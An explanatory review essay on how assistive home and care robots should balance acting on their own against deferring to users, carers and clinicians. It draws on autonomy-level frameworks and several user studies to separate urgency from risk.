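# When robots should act on their own and when they should defer to people: urgency, risk and judgement in assistive robots

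## What choices does a robot have between acting and deferring?

A socially assistive robot helps people mainly through social interaction, such as reminding, prompting, warning or keeping someone company, whereas a powered wheelchair or robotic arm helps by moving things. Maure and Bruno (2025), in *Autonomy in socially assistive robotics*, a systematic review of 70 studies, class socially assistive robots as both assistive robots, which help a user, and socially interactive robots, which communicate with people. Researchers build them for schools, clinics and workplaces, and for older people who want to keep living at home. Assistive robots in the home can remind a person about medication and appointments, offer some companionship, and take repetitive work off relatives and care staff, according to Olatunji, Falcon and colleagues (2025), in *Considerations for designing socially assistive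 robots for older adults*.

A robot in someone's home will eventually detect something that looks dangerous when nobody has asked it to do anything. It can then act, or it can defer, which means leaving the decision to the user, a carer or a professional. A common claim is that people want robots to act in emergencies and defer otherwise, but the support for it comes from small qualitative studies. The claim is also vague, because there are several ways to act or defer, and "emergency" conflates how bad a harm would be with how soon it would happen.

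### One household and one pan

Suppose a woman of eighty-two lives alone with a robot to help her, and her nine-year-old grandson visits after school. The robot can talk, drive from room to room, and phone the woman's daughter or the emergency services. It cannot lift a pan, but it can cut the power to the hob through the home's smart hub. (Olatunji and colleagues favour connecting robots to hubs and sensors in this way, but also warn about hacking and constant monitoring.) One afternoon the woman sets a pan of oil on a high heat and goes to the living room to answer the telephone. The robot detects that the pan is very hot and the kitchen is empty.

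It has roughly six options, which run from the least initiative on the robot's part to the most.

| Option | What the robot does about the pan | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Registers the hot pan and carries on | The oil keeps heating |
| Inform | Tells the woman that the pan is on the hob and very hot | The oil keeps heating |
| Suggest | Tells her, and recommends that she turn the hob off | The oil keeps heating |
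| Ask first | Offers to turn the hob off and waits for her to agree | The oil keeps heating |
| Act unless stopped | Announces that it will turn the hob off in thirty seconds unless she objects | The hob goes off |
| Act and report | Turns the hob off at once and tells her afterwards | The hob is already off |

The sharpest break in the right-hand column is between asking first and acting unless stopped. "Shall I turn the hob off?" and "I'm turning the hob off unless you say no" both give the woman a say, but they lead to different results if she doesn't answer. If she is deep in her phone call, has not heard or has fainted, the robot that asks first leaves the oil on the heat, while the robot that acts unless stopped turns the hob off. Acting unless stopped is worse for her when the robot is wrong. If she has only stepped into the larder for an onion, she comes back to a cooling pan. How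 long the robot should wait for an answer is a separate design problem.

Smaller differences between the options matter too. A robot that informs or suggests leaves the woman to walk to the kitchen herself, while one that asks before acting needs only her agreement, which helps if she has a bad hip. A robot that does nothing defers to her only in a weak sense, because she keeps the decision but doesn't know there is one to make.

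Calling for help is not in the table because it changes whom the robot addresses, rather than going a step further in the same direction. It is a form of escalation, which means passing a decision or an alarm from the user to someone else. The robot can inform the daughter, ask her first, or tell the woman that it will ring the fire service unless she objects.

Newman, Aronson and colleagues (2022), in *Helping People Through Space and Time*, sorted more than 200 papers on assistive robots by whom a robot helps, what it acts on and when it acts. Every option above that involves doing something is proactive in their terms, since the robot moves before any command. Informing and suggesting act on what the woman knows. Cutting the power acts on her surroundings. (A robot can also act on a person's body, for instance by steering the boy away from the stove, but that is seldom a socially assistive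 robot's line of work.)

It can be hard to decide whom the robot should help. Newman and colleagues distinguish people whose goals count alongside the main user's from people the robot merely deals with. Suppose a boy puts a pan on the stove to fry an egg and tells the robot to leave it alone, but his grandmother has told the robot never to let him cook. Asking first doesn't help the robot unless someone has already decided whom it should ask.

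### Levels of robot autonomy

The last three options in the table follow a pattern that engineers have used for decades. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of how people operate undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance, introduced a ten-level scale for dividing a decision between a person and a computer. In the version that later writers usually cite, the person does everything at level 1. The computer offers a full set of alternatives at level 2, a short list at level 3 and a single recommendation at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its recommendation if the person approves. At level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts, and at level 7 it acts and then always informs the person. At level 8 it informs the person only if asked, and at level 9 only if it decides to. At level 10 it decides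 everything and ignores the person.

Asking first is level 5, acting unless stopped is level 6, and acting and then reporting is level 7. Levels 8 to 10 are poorly suited to a home, because a woman who finds her hob off and never learns why can't correct the robot or take more care next time. Informing has no level of its own because the scale came from work on undersea arms, whose operators already have a job to do and want help choosing how to do it. The woman on the telephone has forgotten the pan, so she isn't making a choice that the robot could help with. Later researchers eased this problem by splitting automation into four stages (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out), so that a machine could do a great deal at one stage and little at another.

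Robot autonomy here means how far a robot senses, decides and acts without a person directing it. This definition follows *Toward a framework for levels of robot autonomy in human-robot interaction* (Beer, Fisk and Rogers, 2014), which sets out ten levels, from manual control to full autonomy, but treats sensing, planning and acting as separate jobs that may fall to the person, the robot or both. Their earlier technical report, *Toward a Psychological Framework for Levels of Robot Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction* (2012), framed the design question as what a robot should do, and to what extent, rather than what it can do.

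In the pan example, the robot does the sensing under every option. The planning shifts to it by degrees, as the woman goes from working out what to do, to weighing a recommendation, to approving a plan, to only being able to veto one. The robot does the acting from "ask first" onwards. A robot that only ever informs must therefore recognise an unattended pan just as reliably as one that cuts the power. Deferring well can even require more of the robot. *Workers expect basic social skills but limited autonomy from future robots*, an interview study from June 2026, notes that a more autonomous robot needs attention less often, but that a robot meant to converse and pick up emotional cues needs more autonomy, because it must perceive its social surroundings and react to them by itself.

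A "fully autonomous" robot may therefore still be pursuing a goal that a person set. Maure and Bruno classify robots by their actions and not by their goals, so a robot that a person has sent to fetch food counts as fully autonomous if it performs each step unaided. Newman and colleagues make the same distinction in their account of assistance, in which the user sets the goal and the robot controls its own actions. If the woman has told the robot to switch off the hob whenever she forgets it, a robot that does so and then tells her is carrying out her wishes. If her daughter configured it without telling her, it is not, even though its behaviour would look the same to an observer.

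### When the user must agree, and when the user may object

In their work on robots for older people, Olatunji and colleagues use their own names for the two middle levels. At the "human-oriented semiautonomous" level, the user must explicitly agree before the robot carries out its suggestion. At the "robot-oriented semiautonomous" level, the robot tells the user what it is doing as it begins and continues unless the user objects.

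Requiring agreement keeps the user aware of the robot's behaviour and in control of it, but she has to communicate more. One question about a pan is no burden, but a person who also has to answer questions about the back door, the bath tap, the heating and the post all day may start to say yes without listening. Letting the user object requires less communication, but Olatunji and colleagues warn that she may feel the robot is taking over.

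Their short review covers 42 papers, 21 of them about socially assistive robots for older adults. It presents these drawbacks as general tendencies, without a trial comparing the two levels. Both drawbacks are plausible, but the review includes no estimate of how large they are or when one outweighs the other.

The robot-oriented level also differs from "act unless stopped" as the table defines it. Olatunji and colleagues describe a robot that informs the user while it starts the action. If the action is slow, such as tidying a room, the user has plenty of time to object. Cutting the power to a hob takes an instant, so the woman cannot stop it if the robot tells her only as it acts, and the robot is in effect acting and reporting. She can object in time only if the robot waits before acting, and the oil gets hotter while it waits.

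### Robot autonomy and personal autonomy

Personal autonomy is a person's ability and right to make their own decisions. Because personal autonomy and robot autonomy share a word, it is easy to assume that the woman or the robot can gain control only if the other loses it.

*A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction* (Kim, Anthis and Sebo, 2024) divides autonomy into six forms. Kim and colleagues reviewed 500 research papers that mention autonomy. Of these, 238 used the word only as a label, and 235 stated or implied a definition. In 178 of those 235, autonomy meant how far the robot runs without a human operator's involvement, which Kim and colleagues call operational autonomy. Intentional autonomy is how far the robot itself works towards a goal that it represents internally. Shared autonomy is how far operator and robot are both purposefully involved. Non-deterministic autonomy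 is how much of the robot's behaviour nobody specified in advance. Cognitive autonomy covers reasoning and deciding, and physical autonomy covers moving and acting in the world.

A robot can have one form of autonomy without much of the other. If it follows a fixed rule to cut the power when the hob is on and the kitchen has been empty for five minutes, it needs no operator, so its operational autonomy is high. But its non-deterministic autonomy is low, because a programmer specified its behaviour. A robot that works out for itself whether a pan on the hob is dangerous would be high on both. People might well feel differently about the two robots. One study linked more robot autonomy to more trust, and another linked it to less. Kim and colleagues suggest this is because the researchers were measuring different kinds of autonomy.

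Many older models treat involvement as a fixed quantity, so if the human does 90% of the work, the robot does 10%. Kim and colleagues instead treat the human's involvement and the robot's as independent. A person steering a remote-controlled robot is heavily involved and the robot hardly at all. With a swarm of drones, both the operator and the drones are heavily involved. When a robot wanders at random, neither the person nor the robot has much purposeful involvement.

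Being involved in running a robot is not the same as having personal autonomy, and Kim and colleagues connect the two only briefly, in a discussion of future questions. They note that robots may make people feel that their autonomy is threatened, or may preserve it by helping them. This is a conceptual point, not a measurement, but the household example illustrates it. A robot that notices the pan unprompted and reminds the woman has a fair amount of autonomy, and it may be the reason she can still cook for herself. A robot that cuts the power every time she leaves the kitchen has more autonomy and leaves her with less say. If her daughter watches through the robot's camera and switches the hob off from the office, the robot has almost no autonomy, but the woman still loses some of hers to her daughter.

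Kim and colleagues also find that philosophers and psychologists have used "human autonomy" to mean both self-determination, which is control over one's own choices, and independence, which is freedom from outside control. A woman who tells the robot to turn the hob off after ten minutes is less independent in the sense that she relies on a machine, but she still exercises self-determination because she has decided how her kitchen should work.

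### Urgency, risk, and what else the choice depends on

Urgency is how little time remains before harm, compared with the time a person needs to answer or act. Suppose a pan of oil on the hob will catch fire in four minutes. If the woman the robot assists is in the next room and can reach the hob in twenty seconds, a spoken warning is enough and the situation is not very urgent. If she is asleep upstairs without her hearing aids, the situation is urgent even with the same four minutes left, so the robot cannot judge urgency from the oil's temperature alone.

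Risk is how likely harm is and how bad it would be, whatever the time available. A task can be very risky and not urgent at all. On Monday the robot reads the label on a new box of tablets, which the woman means to start on Thursday, and matches it to a blood thinner that she already takes under another brand name. Taking both could cause serious bleeding. But there are three days in which to ring the pharmacist, and the robot loses nothing by telling her and leaving the call to her. Now suppose the robot makes the match only on Thursday, when she has both tablets in her hand and a glass of water in the other. The possible injury is the same and hardly less likely. The time has shrunk from days to seconds, and the robot has to speak up at once. (Milk about to boil over is the opposite case, urgent and trivial.)

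High risk is a reason to want a person's judgement, but in an urgent situation that judgement may not arrive in time. Maure and Bruno, drawing on an earlier review, note that less autonomous robots can be preferable for highly critical tasks that raise concerns about human safety, and for tasks that need a clear chain of accountability. This is consistent with the idea that robots should act in emergencies, because a robot can defer when the risk is high but the situation isn't urgent. The choice is hard when both risk and urgency are high.

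In those cases, it also matters whether anybody can undo the action. If the robot cuts the power by mistake, the woman turns the hob back on and dinner is a few minutes late. If it calls the fire service by mistake, she can apologise, but the fire engine has already come out and the neighbours have seen it.

The other factor is how much social interpretation the situation needs, meaning how much the robot must understand about people's intentions, relationships and moods to know what is happening. Smoking oil in an empty kitchen needs very little. A boy shouting "Let go of me!" in the hallway while his grandmother tries to button his coat needs much more, because a child in real danger could shout the same words. If the robot mistakenly phones the police, it cannot undo the call.

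## How do urgency and risk change what people want a robot to do?

Researchers use posters, storyboards and written descriptions to ask people what they want a robot to do in dangerous situations, such as a child running in front of a car, because staging them would be unsafe. Few of the people who answer have lived with a robot.

### Four dilemmas in Karlsruhe

In *Public Perspectives on Robot Intervention*, Mital, Gnisa and colleagues (2026) describe an exhibit they set up at a five-day public event run by the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology in Karlsruhe, Germany. Four posters stood in a circle, and no staff guided the passers-by, who included families and older people. Each poster described a dilemma and two things a robot could do, one in blue and one in orange. Visitors picked one, wrote its possible consequences on a sticky note of the same colour, and stuck the note on a board beside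 the poster.

| Dilemma | Robot | Blue option | Orange option |
|---|---|---|---|
| A child runs into the road at rush hour while the parents are busy | Pepper | Stop the child at once | Inform the parents |
| An elderly woman struggles to find her change at a checkout with a long queue | Pepper | Help her while she pays | Ask other customers to help |
| Two children start fighting at break and no staff are in sight | NAO | Separate them at once | Call a teacher |
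| In a pandemic, a young woman and an elderly man both urgently need care, and resources are scarce | NAO | Decide quickly who gets treated first | Wait for a doctor |

Pepper and NAO are humanoid robots. Pepper is about 1.2 metres tall and moves on wheels, while NAO is under 60 centimetres tall and would have trouble separating two fighting ten-year-olds. The posters didn't explain what either robot could do, and there was no distinction between them in the notes. In effect, visitors were judging an imaginary robot that could do whatever the poster proposed.

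Visitors left 65 notes, which Mital and colleagues sorted into three themes. One was the difference between a clear emergency and a situation that needs interpretation. Many who wrote about the child in the road wanted the robot to step in immediately, and put saving a life ahead of damage to property or the parents' responsibility. Visitors were more hesitant about the school, where children who look as if they are fighting may only be playing. They suggested that the robot watch, give a spoken warning or fetch an adult. Mital and colleagues took the hesitation as discomfort with letting a machine judge whether the children were fighting.

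Some visitors also worried that people who depend on robots to solve problems would become lazy, get worse at solving them, or stop feeling obliged to help one another. Others welcomed robots as help for people who are overloaded, disabled or under stress.

The remaining theme, the moral limits of a robot's decisions, came from the hospital dilemma, a case of triage (deciding which patient to treat first). Some visitors insisted that all lives are equal and that the robot should try to save both patients, which neither option allowed. Others asked who decides what a life is worth, and whether anyone can hand such a choice over. A few proposed criteria for choosing, such as a patient's contribution to society or role in a family. Several objected to a robot deciding at all because they thought life-and-death choices belong to humans.

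These triage answers don't fit well with the claim that people want robots to act in emergencies. Both patients need care urgently, and the wrong choice could kill one of them, so the risk is about as high as when the child is in the road. If urgency and risk alone determined what people want, visitors should have wanted the robot to decide. One difference is that nobody loses anything when Pepper stops the child, whereas treating one patient first takes care away from the other.

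Mital and colleagues could not count how many visitors held each of these views because visitors used the colours inconsistently, so they report the findings only in words like "many" and "several". The four posters drew sixty-five notes, an average of about sixteen each, and a visitor could write more than one. The researchers collected no demographic data and could not ask what an unclear note meant. They also point out that people might reason differently when faced with a real robot and a real danger. The exhibit is reasonable evidence that some people distinguish emergencies from ambiguous situations on their own, but it does not show how common this is.

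Even a perfect count would not have separated urgency from risk, because the posters change both together, along with the place, the people and what the robot would physically do. A child in traffic could die within seconds, while a woman looking for coins is in no danger and the only people in a hurry are those in the queue. Someone who wants Pepper to act in the road might be thinking of the few seconds left, the danger of death, the child's age, or how clear the situation is.

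### Where the general claim comes from

Mital and colleagues link their results to a broader claim that people expect assistive robots to act quickly and on their own when a situation is clearly dangerous or urgent, and to be cautious and often defer when the risk is lower and context matters more. They cite one source for this claim, *Socially Assistive Robots as Decision Makers in the Wild* (2023), a short account of design workshops by Ahmed, Cosio and colleagues.

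Ahmed and colleagues ran five workshops with 30 participants to design a robot companion for visits to nature. Each of the first three covered one topic (the robot's appearance, its behaviour or the surroundings), and participants chose their three favourite themes. In the fourth, five groups combined the themes into robot concepts, and in the fifth, participants improved the concepts and made storyboards and video sketches of them. Ahmed and colleagues then drew lessons about decision-making from three of the five concepts. They did not measure how much participants wanted a robot to decide by itself in dangerous or safe situations.

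The concept closest to an emergency is a robot called Zeus. In the storyboard, Zeus and its user come to a frozen lake. Zeus scans the ice and advises the user not to walk on it, but the user doesn't trust the advice and walks out anyway. Zeus accepts this and stays without repeating the warning. When the user falls through the ice and starts to drown, Zeus throws a buoy and then drags the user ashore.

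The storyboard fits only half of the claim. Zeus does act fast when the user is drowning, but it also defers over something that could kill the user, so it can't be deferring because the risk is low. A better explanation is that there was still time. On the shore, the user could listen, think and turn back, and in the water there was nothing left for the user to decide. (The risk rose as well, because an accident that might happen had become one that was happening. So even this story doesn't isolate the effect of time.)

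It also leaves out the harder case in which Zeus rescues someone who has refused rescue. The user had turned down advice, but a drowning person presumably wants to be pulled out.

Ahmed and colleagues seem to have mixed views of the warning. They describe Zeus as a companion that respected the user's opinion, but also fault it for giving important information in a way that didn't catch the user's attention. These judgements lead to different designs. Zeus was right to drop the subject if the user understood the warning and decided to take the chance. But if the user never really took the warning in, they hadn't made an informed decision, and Zeus should have tried again before they reached the ice.

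Another group imagined G3, a robot that can change shape to fit in a backpack. G3 checks whether wild fruit is edible before it lets the user eat any, but it also wakes the user in the middle of the night because it has mistakenly sensed danger. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that a robot should be protective but that people can't trust its judgement in every situation. Another robot from the same workshops lets a person walk onto thin ice, so the designs don't show a shared view about when a robot should defer.

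The general claim may still be true, and the Karlsruhe notes about the child in the road are consistent with it. But the workshops don't independently confirm it. The citation leads back to a few stories that participants made up, and in the most relevant one the robot defers on a deadly risk.

### What users, carers and clinical staff want a robot to do unprompted

Korchut, Szklener and colleagues (2017), in *Challenges for Service Robots*, asked a much larger group about robots for people with early Alzheimer's disease or mild cognitive impairment, which means problems with memory or thinking that are less severe than dementia. They based their questionnaire on two focus groups, one of eight clinical staff in Poland and one of ten carers in Spain. The respondents were 100 clinical staff, 81 carers and 83 potential users at two centres, in Lublin and Barcelona.

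Staff and carers agreed that after a sudden, serious event such as a fall or loss of consciousness, the robot should alert relatives and emergency services by itself. Korchut and colleagues extend this to safety functions in general. They want the robot to act on its own when there is an obstacle on the floor, the user has left a gas or electrical appliance unattended, or a dose of medication is due. Their reason is that the user may be unable to act or may not realise that anything needs doing.

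They would have the robot wait for the user to ask before doing other tasks, such as carrying heavy things, preparing food, helping with dressing, reading a book, turning off the television, and reminding the user about important dates and medical appointments. According to Korchut and colleagues, none of these directly affects health or safety. Appointment reminders fit poorly on this list, because a person who has forgotten an appointment is unlikely to ask for a reminder.

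This division follows risk more than urgency. A fall needs attention now, while a tablet due at six o'clock may leave plenty of time, but the robot is supposed to take the initiative in both cases. Most of the automatic functions don't take a decision away from anyone, so the division gives only limited support to the rule that more risk calls for more initiative from the robot. A reminder leaves the user free to skip the tablet, and an alarm after a fall passes the problem to another person. Only a few functions, such as clearing an obstacle or dealing with the gas, have the robot change something itself.

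The study also provides weaker evidence on this question than its 264 questionnaires suggest, because its percentages mostly concern whether a robot needs a function, not whether it should use that function unprompted. Korchut and colleagues mainly describe respondents' views on unprompted use in words rather than numbers. They do report a split over activities that keep the mind working. Staff and carers wanted the robot to start these itself, but users preferred, by 60 to 40, that it wait for a request.

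Disagreement between users and the people who look after them runs through the whole survey. Calling for help when something happens to the user was a priority for 64% of users, 79% of carers and 87% of staff. For checking that the user takes medication correctly, the figures were 52%, 64% and 93%. For recognising strangers and telling the family about their visits, they were 40%, 61% and 82%. Reminders about meals and drinks appealed to only about a quarter of users, compared with 54% of carers and 67% of staff. (Unwanted help of this everyday kind is a problem of its own.)

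Korchut and colleagues describe the carers and staff as paternalistic, meaning they would interfere with a person's choices for that person's own good. They trace this to a fear of leaving a patient alone with a robot that can't fully replace a human carer. Carers and clinical staff are more likely than users to want a robot to take charge of safety. Answers about an imaginary robot may also be too favourable. Over 80% of the respondents accepted the idea of a robot caregiver, but only about half were ready to be cared for by one now.

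Older people who used a real robot gave a similar answer. In *Robotic support for older adults with cognitive and mobility impairments*, Olatunji, Shim and colleagues (2025) interviewed twelve people aged 60 to 97, seven of whom had a cognitive impairment. They watched and used Stretch, a wheeled robot with a telescoping arm, in a house set up for research. A researcher steered it with a game controller to imitate a robot that obeys spoken commands. The participants were happy for such a robot to clean, recharge itself and scan the home for hazards on its own, but they wanted the final say, including the power to veto or halt its actions.

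That sounds like a robot that acts unless stopped, which leaves them the final say only if they are able to object in time.

### Why people wanted control when health was at stake

In *Preserving Sense of Agency* (Yang, Patel and colleagues, 2025), participants gave robots the most freedom when little could go wrong, and wanted to take over when someone's health depended on the result. This is close to the opposite of the common claim.

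They surveyed 21 people at an American university. Everyone watched a 90-second video of Stretch doing household jobs and then read about four versions of it. The first was fully autonomous and could start a task without a command if it judged that the task needed doing. The second learned from the user's demonstrations and then worked by itself. A professional operator steered the third over the internet, and the user steered the fourth, also remotely.

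For each version, participants answered six questions on a five-point scale about their sense of agency, which is the feeling of controlling one's actions and their results. The questions covered matters such as control, predictability and responsibility. Yang and colleagues averaged the answers and fitted a regression, which can be written as

sense of agency = 3.365 − 0.865A − 1.996T + 0.980(A × T) + 1.250R

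Here A is 1 if the robot acts autonomously, T is 1 if a third party programs or operates it, and R is 1 if the user trusts that third party. Each is otherwise 0. Without the bonus for trust, the formula gives these scores:

| Robot | A | T | Predicted sense of agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steered by the user | 0 | 0 | 3.4 |
| Programmed by the user | 1 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Fully autonomous, programmed by the manufacturer | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
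| Steered by a professional operator | 0 | 1 | 1.4 |

A third party lowers the score more than twice as much as autonomous action does. The two effects also interact. Autonomous action lowers the score by 0.865 points when the user has programmed the robot, but raises it slightly, by 0.115 points (−0.865 + 0.980), when a third party is involved. Participants who had already lost control to a stranger didn't much mind whether the stranger had written the program or was holding the joystick. Trust made a large difference, raising the score for the operator's robot to 2.6, about the same as for the robot the user had programmed.

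This supports the view of Kim and colleagues that a robot can gain autonomy without a person losing control.

Participants then ranked the four robots for eight household tasks. Yang and colleagues dropped two tasks because participants had understood them differently. The remaining six formed three pairs.

Two of the tasks, watering the plants and bringing in the mail, were chores to do while the user was away. Participants preferred the fully autonomous robot and the one they had programmed for these. Over 90% of those who remarked that the tasks were low in risk ranked one of those two robots first. Participants ranked the professional operator low, partly because they didn't want a stranger to see their parcels and perhaps their address.

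For the next two tasks, feeding the dog and playing board games with the user's ill mother, the most common first choice was to steer the robot oneself. Participants split over their second choice, with 43% preferring the robot they had programmed to the one with a professional operator. Those who preferred the operator often wanted a person involved, even a stranger, and one compared it to hiring a pet sitter. So people who wanted the robot to be less autonomous did not always want more control themselves.

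The last two tasks were making a snack for a child with allergies and fetching the user's prescribed medication during recovery from surgery. Participants overwhelmingly wanted to steer the robot themselves, and the fully autonomous robot was their last choice. "I only trust myself here," one wrote. Across the tasks, participants wanted to be more involved when the possible consequences were more serious, and when the helper was a robot rather than a person.

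The sample is small and narrow. Eighteen of the 21 participants were women, all were between 18 and 34, and none had used the robots they ranked. Yang and colleagues say that age and education may have shaped the answers. A young adult who is confident with a remote control may want to use one more than an 82-year-old woman does. Some participants even gave a lower rank to the robot they would steer because they doubted their ability to control it.

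Still, of these studies, this one examines most directly how people's preferences change as the stakes rise, and it counts against the common claim in two ways. People did not want the robot to act alone where the stakes were highest, nor did they want it to defer where the stakes were low, at least for chores they had already decided to hand over.

### Danger that the robot causes and danger that it finds

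Part of the conflict may come from two meanings of "risk". In Yang and colleagues' tasks, the robot would create the danger by doing its job badly, for example by serving the wrong snack to a child with allergies. In the Karlsruhe road and frozen lake scenarios, a person is already in danger and stays in danger if the robot doesn't act. Someone could consistently distrust a robot with the snack and still want it to grab a child in danger.

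Other studies found that people want a say when the robot itself might cause danger. In *Towards Equitable Robotic Furnishing Agents for Aging-in-Place* (2026), a design study of robotic furniture, participants often wanted the furniture to ask before it closed a drawer or moved, partly to avoid injury. *REX* (2024) examined how a robot should repair and explain its own failures. Participants were willing to let the robot proceed with a repair only if the consequences were minor. When it detected a safety risk, they wanted it to stop, tell them and let them help decide what to do.

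People who want the robot to stop still want it to act quickly and on its own. They would not want it to ask permission before it stops pouring boiling water on someone's hand. But stopping also returns control to the user, so a person can want the robot to act instantly and still want to decide what happens next. Stopping helps less when the robot didn't cause the danger, as when a pan is on fire and stopping beside it makes nobody safer.

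*If It's Safe, Don't Ask*, the title of a 2026 paper by Leusmann, Schömbs and colleagues, is a concise rule for when a robot should act on its own. The subtitle links user involvement in risky robot behaviours with less frustration. The rule's meaning depends on whether "it" refers to the robot's action or to the situation. If "it" is the action, the robot should cut the power to a hob with burning oil on it without asking, because that is a safe action in a dangerous situation. It should ask before giving someone a pill, which is a risky action in a calm situation. If "it" is the situation, the robot would ask before cutting the power and give the pill without asking.

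People may want to approve an action for reasons besides how bad its consequences could be. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) studied 20 students who used a general-purpose AI agent on a computer. They gave it a lot of freedom to find files and compare information, but nearly all wanted to confirm before it sent an email. The study attributes this not only to the size of the consequences but also to emails being impossible to take back and visible to other people. Students using a software agent are a poor stand-in for older people with a robot, but the same two features distinguish calling the fire service from cutting the power to the hob.

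### Does the time available explain the difference?

Perhaps people want control over serious decisions when they have time to make them, and fast action when they don't. This would explain why Yang and colleagues' participants wanted to make the snack themselves and why the Karlsruhe visitors wanted Pepper to grab the child. None of Yang and colleagues' tasks involved time pressure. For the riskiest tasks, their participants preferred a robot that does nothing until its user picks up the controls, and such a robot would be useless for a child already in the road.

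The same idea fits the frozen lake example, where Zeus leaves the decision to the user on the shore but takes over once the user is in the water. It also fits Korchut and colleagues' finding that staff and carers agreed about alarms after a fall, because a person who has lost consciousness can't answer in time, however slowly the harm develops.

So the idea does better than the common claim, which wrongly predicts that people will want robots to take over whenever the risk is high. It still fails in two of the four Karlsruhe dilemmas.

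In the school fight, a child could get hurt within seconds and no staff are in sight, but visitors hesitated because they weren't sure that a robot could tell a fight from a game. In *Aligning Robot's Behaviours and Users' Perceptions Through Participatory Prototyping* (2021), a group of workshop participants quickly decided that attending to a lost child in a shopping mall was too delicate for any robot. They had Pepper direct lost adults instead, and made it wait for people to approach. Participants in the workshops also worried that Pepper had nothing like a uniform to show a child that it was safe to talk to. A lost child may well need help soon, but a robot that frightens the child or misjudges an approaching adult could make things worse. Urgency is a reason for a robot to act only if people believe that it understands what is going on.

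In the hospital triage, the other case, several visitors rejected a robot's decision even though both patients needed care urgently. They might have thought that a doctor would arrive in time, in which case their answers fit the idea after all. The poster listed "wait for a doctor" as an option without saying how long the wait would be or what would happen to the patients meanwhile. But some visitors wrote notes objecting to the choice itself. If they believe that no machine should rank two lives, neither a shorter wait nor a quick robot gives them a reason to change their minds.

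Another possible explanation is that people respond to the source of the danger rather than to the time available. They may want control whenever the robot's own action could do harm, and welcome its help whenever the danger is already there. In Yang and colleagues' unhurried tasks, the danger is that the robot will make a mistake. In the road and lake cases, time is short and the danger comes from something other than the robot. Both explanations predict the same answers in all of these cases, so the evidence can't decide between them.

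None of the studies named here varied urgency and risk independently, which researchers would need to do to separate their effects. Mital and colleagues changed both from poster to poster. Yang and colleagues varied how serious the consequences could be but did not include time as a factor.

The experiment would be simple. The woman on the telephone would have a robot that could only switch off the hob. Researchers would tell some participants that the pan contains oil that will catch fire, and others that it contains milk that will boil over. They would tell half of each group that this will happen in ten minutes, and the other half that it will happen in twenty seconds. They would then ask everyone whether the robot should ask first or switch off the hob at once.

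If time is what matters, the effect of risk should reverse as time runs out. Participants should be keener for the robot to ask about the oil than about the milk when ten minutes are left, but less keen when only twenty seconds are left. If what matters is whether the robot's action could do harm, participants should let it switch off the hob in all four cases, since doing so by mistake would do the woman very little harm. Researchers could then repeat the experiment with a robot that has to carry the hot pan past her to the sink. If participants strongly wanted the robot to ask first, even with twenty seconds left, that would support the explanation based on harm from the robot's action.

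They should also ask older users, carers and clinical staff the questions separately. Korchut and colleagues found gaps of 20 to 40 percentage points between users and staff on several safety functions, and an average across all three groups would hide those gaps.

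## When nothing is urgent, when is a robot's help unwelcome?

A robot in a nursing home reminds a resident that physiotherapy starts in ten minutes. She says she isn't going. Nobody is in danger and she can make up the session later in the week, so the robot has plenty of time to find out what she means. But its only information is a calendar entry and her refusal.

She might have slept badly, or her hip might hurt more than usual. Her son may be coming at three. She may have quarrelled with the woman who exercises next to her, or she may say no every Tuesday and go quite happily once somebody mentions the coffee afterwards. A carer who has known her for two years can often tell which it is from her habits, her relationships and her tone of voice. The carer would fetch a nurse for the pain, move the session for the son and mention the coffee on a Tuesday. A robot that handles every refusal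 in the same way will either nag a woman in pain or leave behind one who wanted some encouragement. (Visitors to the Karlsruhe exhibit had a similar doubt about whether a robot could tell a school fight from a game.)

### Who wanted the robot to persuade her

The example is close to a real plan. Zhong and Schmiedel (2025), in *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, studied what people at a Swiss nursing home wanted from a robot that would find residents, remind them about therapy and walk them there. Eight carers, five therapists, five residents, three relatives and two bystanders took part. In interviews, they discussed each of the robot's tasks and chose the three values that mattered most for that task from 14 cards, which included safety, privacy and autonomy. The researchers also held two focus groups, and in one they showed residents how a real robot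 might behave.

All the groups agreed that a resident should decide whether she goes to therapy. But carers, therapists, relatives and bystanders, though not residents, stressed that the robot should try to motivate her before accepting a refusal. They saw therapy as good for her, so encouraging her was part of caring for her. "It should motivate but not decide," one relative said. Another wanted the robot to show some authority, as long as it was polite.

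There were only five residents, and they didn't necessarily object to persuasion. Still, Korchut and colleagues found a similar difference: carers and clinical staff wanted robots to take more charge of safety than users wanted them to.

It is also hard to specify how much persuasion is enough. One therapist said that staff always try at least twice but have to sense how firm a refusal is: "When are the residents weighing things up and when do you have no chance?" The therapist doubted that a robot could sense this. Carers and therapists had learned from experience which approach works with which resident. A few participants would let the robot mention a resident's progress in therapy to encourage her, but one carer warned against misusing health information in this way.

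Therapists wanted the robot to tell them when a resident refuses, so that they could step in. Zhong and Schmiedel regard this as a compromise between respecting the resident's choice and looking after her health. But it is a compromise only if the therapist is also willing to accept her refusal. If a therapist appears every time she turns the robot down, refusing does little more than change who tries to persuade her. Zhong and Schmiedel also warn that residents could come to feel that staff are watching them through the robot.

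Carers were less willing to accept a refusal when a resident wanted to walk back from therapy alone. One resident didn't want to tell the robot where to go, and another didn't want to burden it. But carers pointed out that some residents can't judge the danger and staff may then be unable to find them. One carer said that safety comes first in this situation. Zhong and Schmiedel would have the robot negotiate, accept the resident's decision and notify staff. That seems reasonable for someone who just walks slowly, but for someone who gets lost, it works only if a staff member is free to come.

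These interviews are good evidence of the reasons people give, but 23 people connected with one home can't show how common each view is.

### Why people turn down useful help

A person may refuse help that would make a task easier. Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, in *Should I Help?*, draw on psychological research to explain why. Accepting help can make someone look incompetent, make the result feel less like their own work, leave them owing the helper a favour, or deprive them of practice. Ramnauth and colleagues expect people to worry less about looking incompetent or owing a favour when the helper is a robot. This probably won't be true of everyone, since the Swiss resident didn't want to burden the robot.

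In their model, a robot should offer help if the benefit to the person is greater than the cost. One version measures the benefit by the time saved on a job that the person and the robot can share. If *h* is the person's skill and *r* is the robot's, and skill means speed, then

time saved = 1/*h* − 1/(*h* + *r*)

Suppose the robot takes an hour to fold a basket of laundry. A man who takes thirty minutes alone would finish in twenty with the robot's help, saving ten minutes. A woman who takes ten minutes alone would save less than a minute and a half, and might reasonably find the offer annoying.

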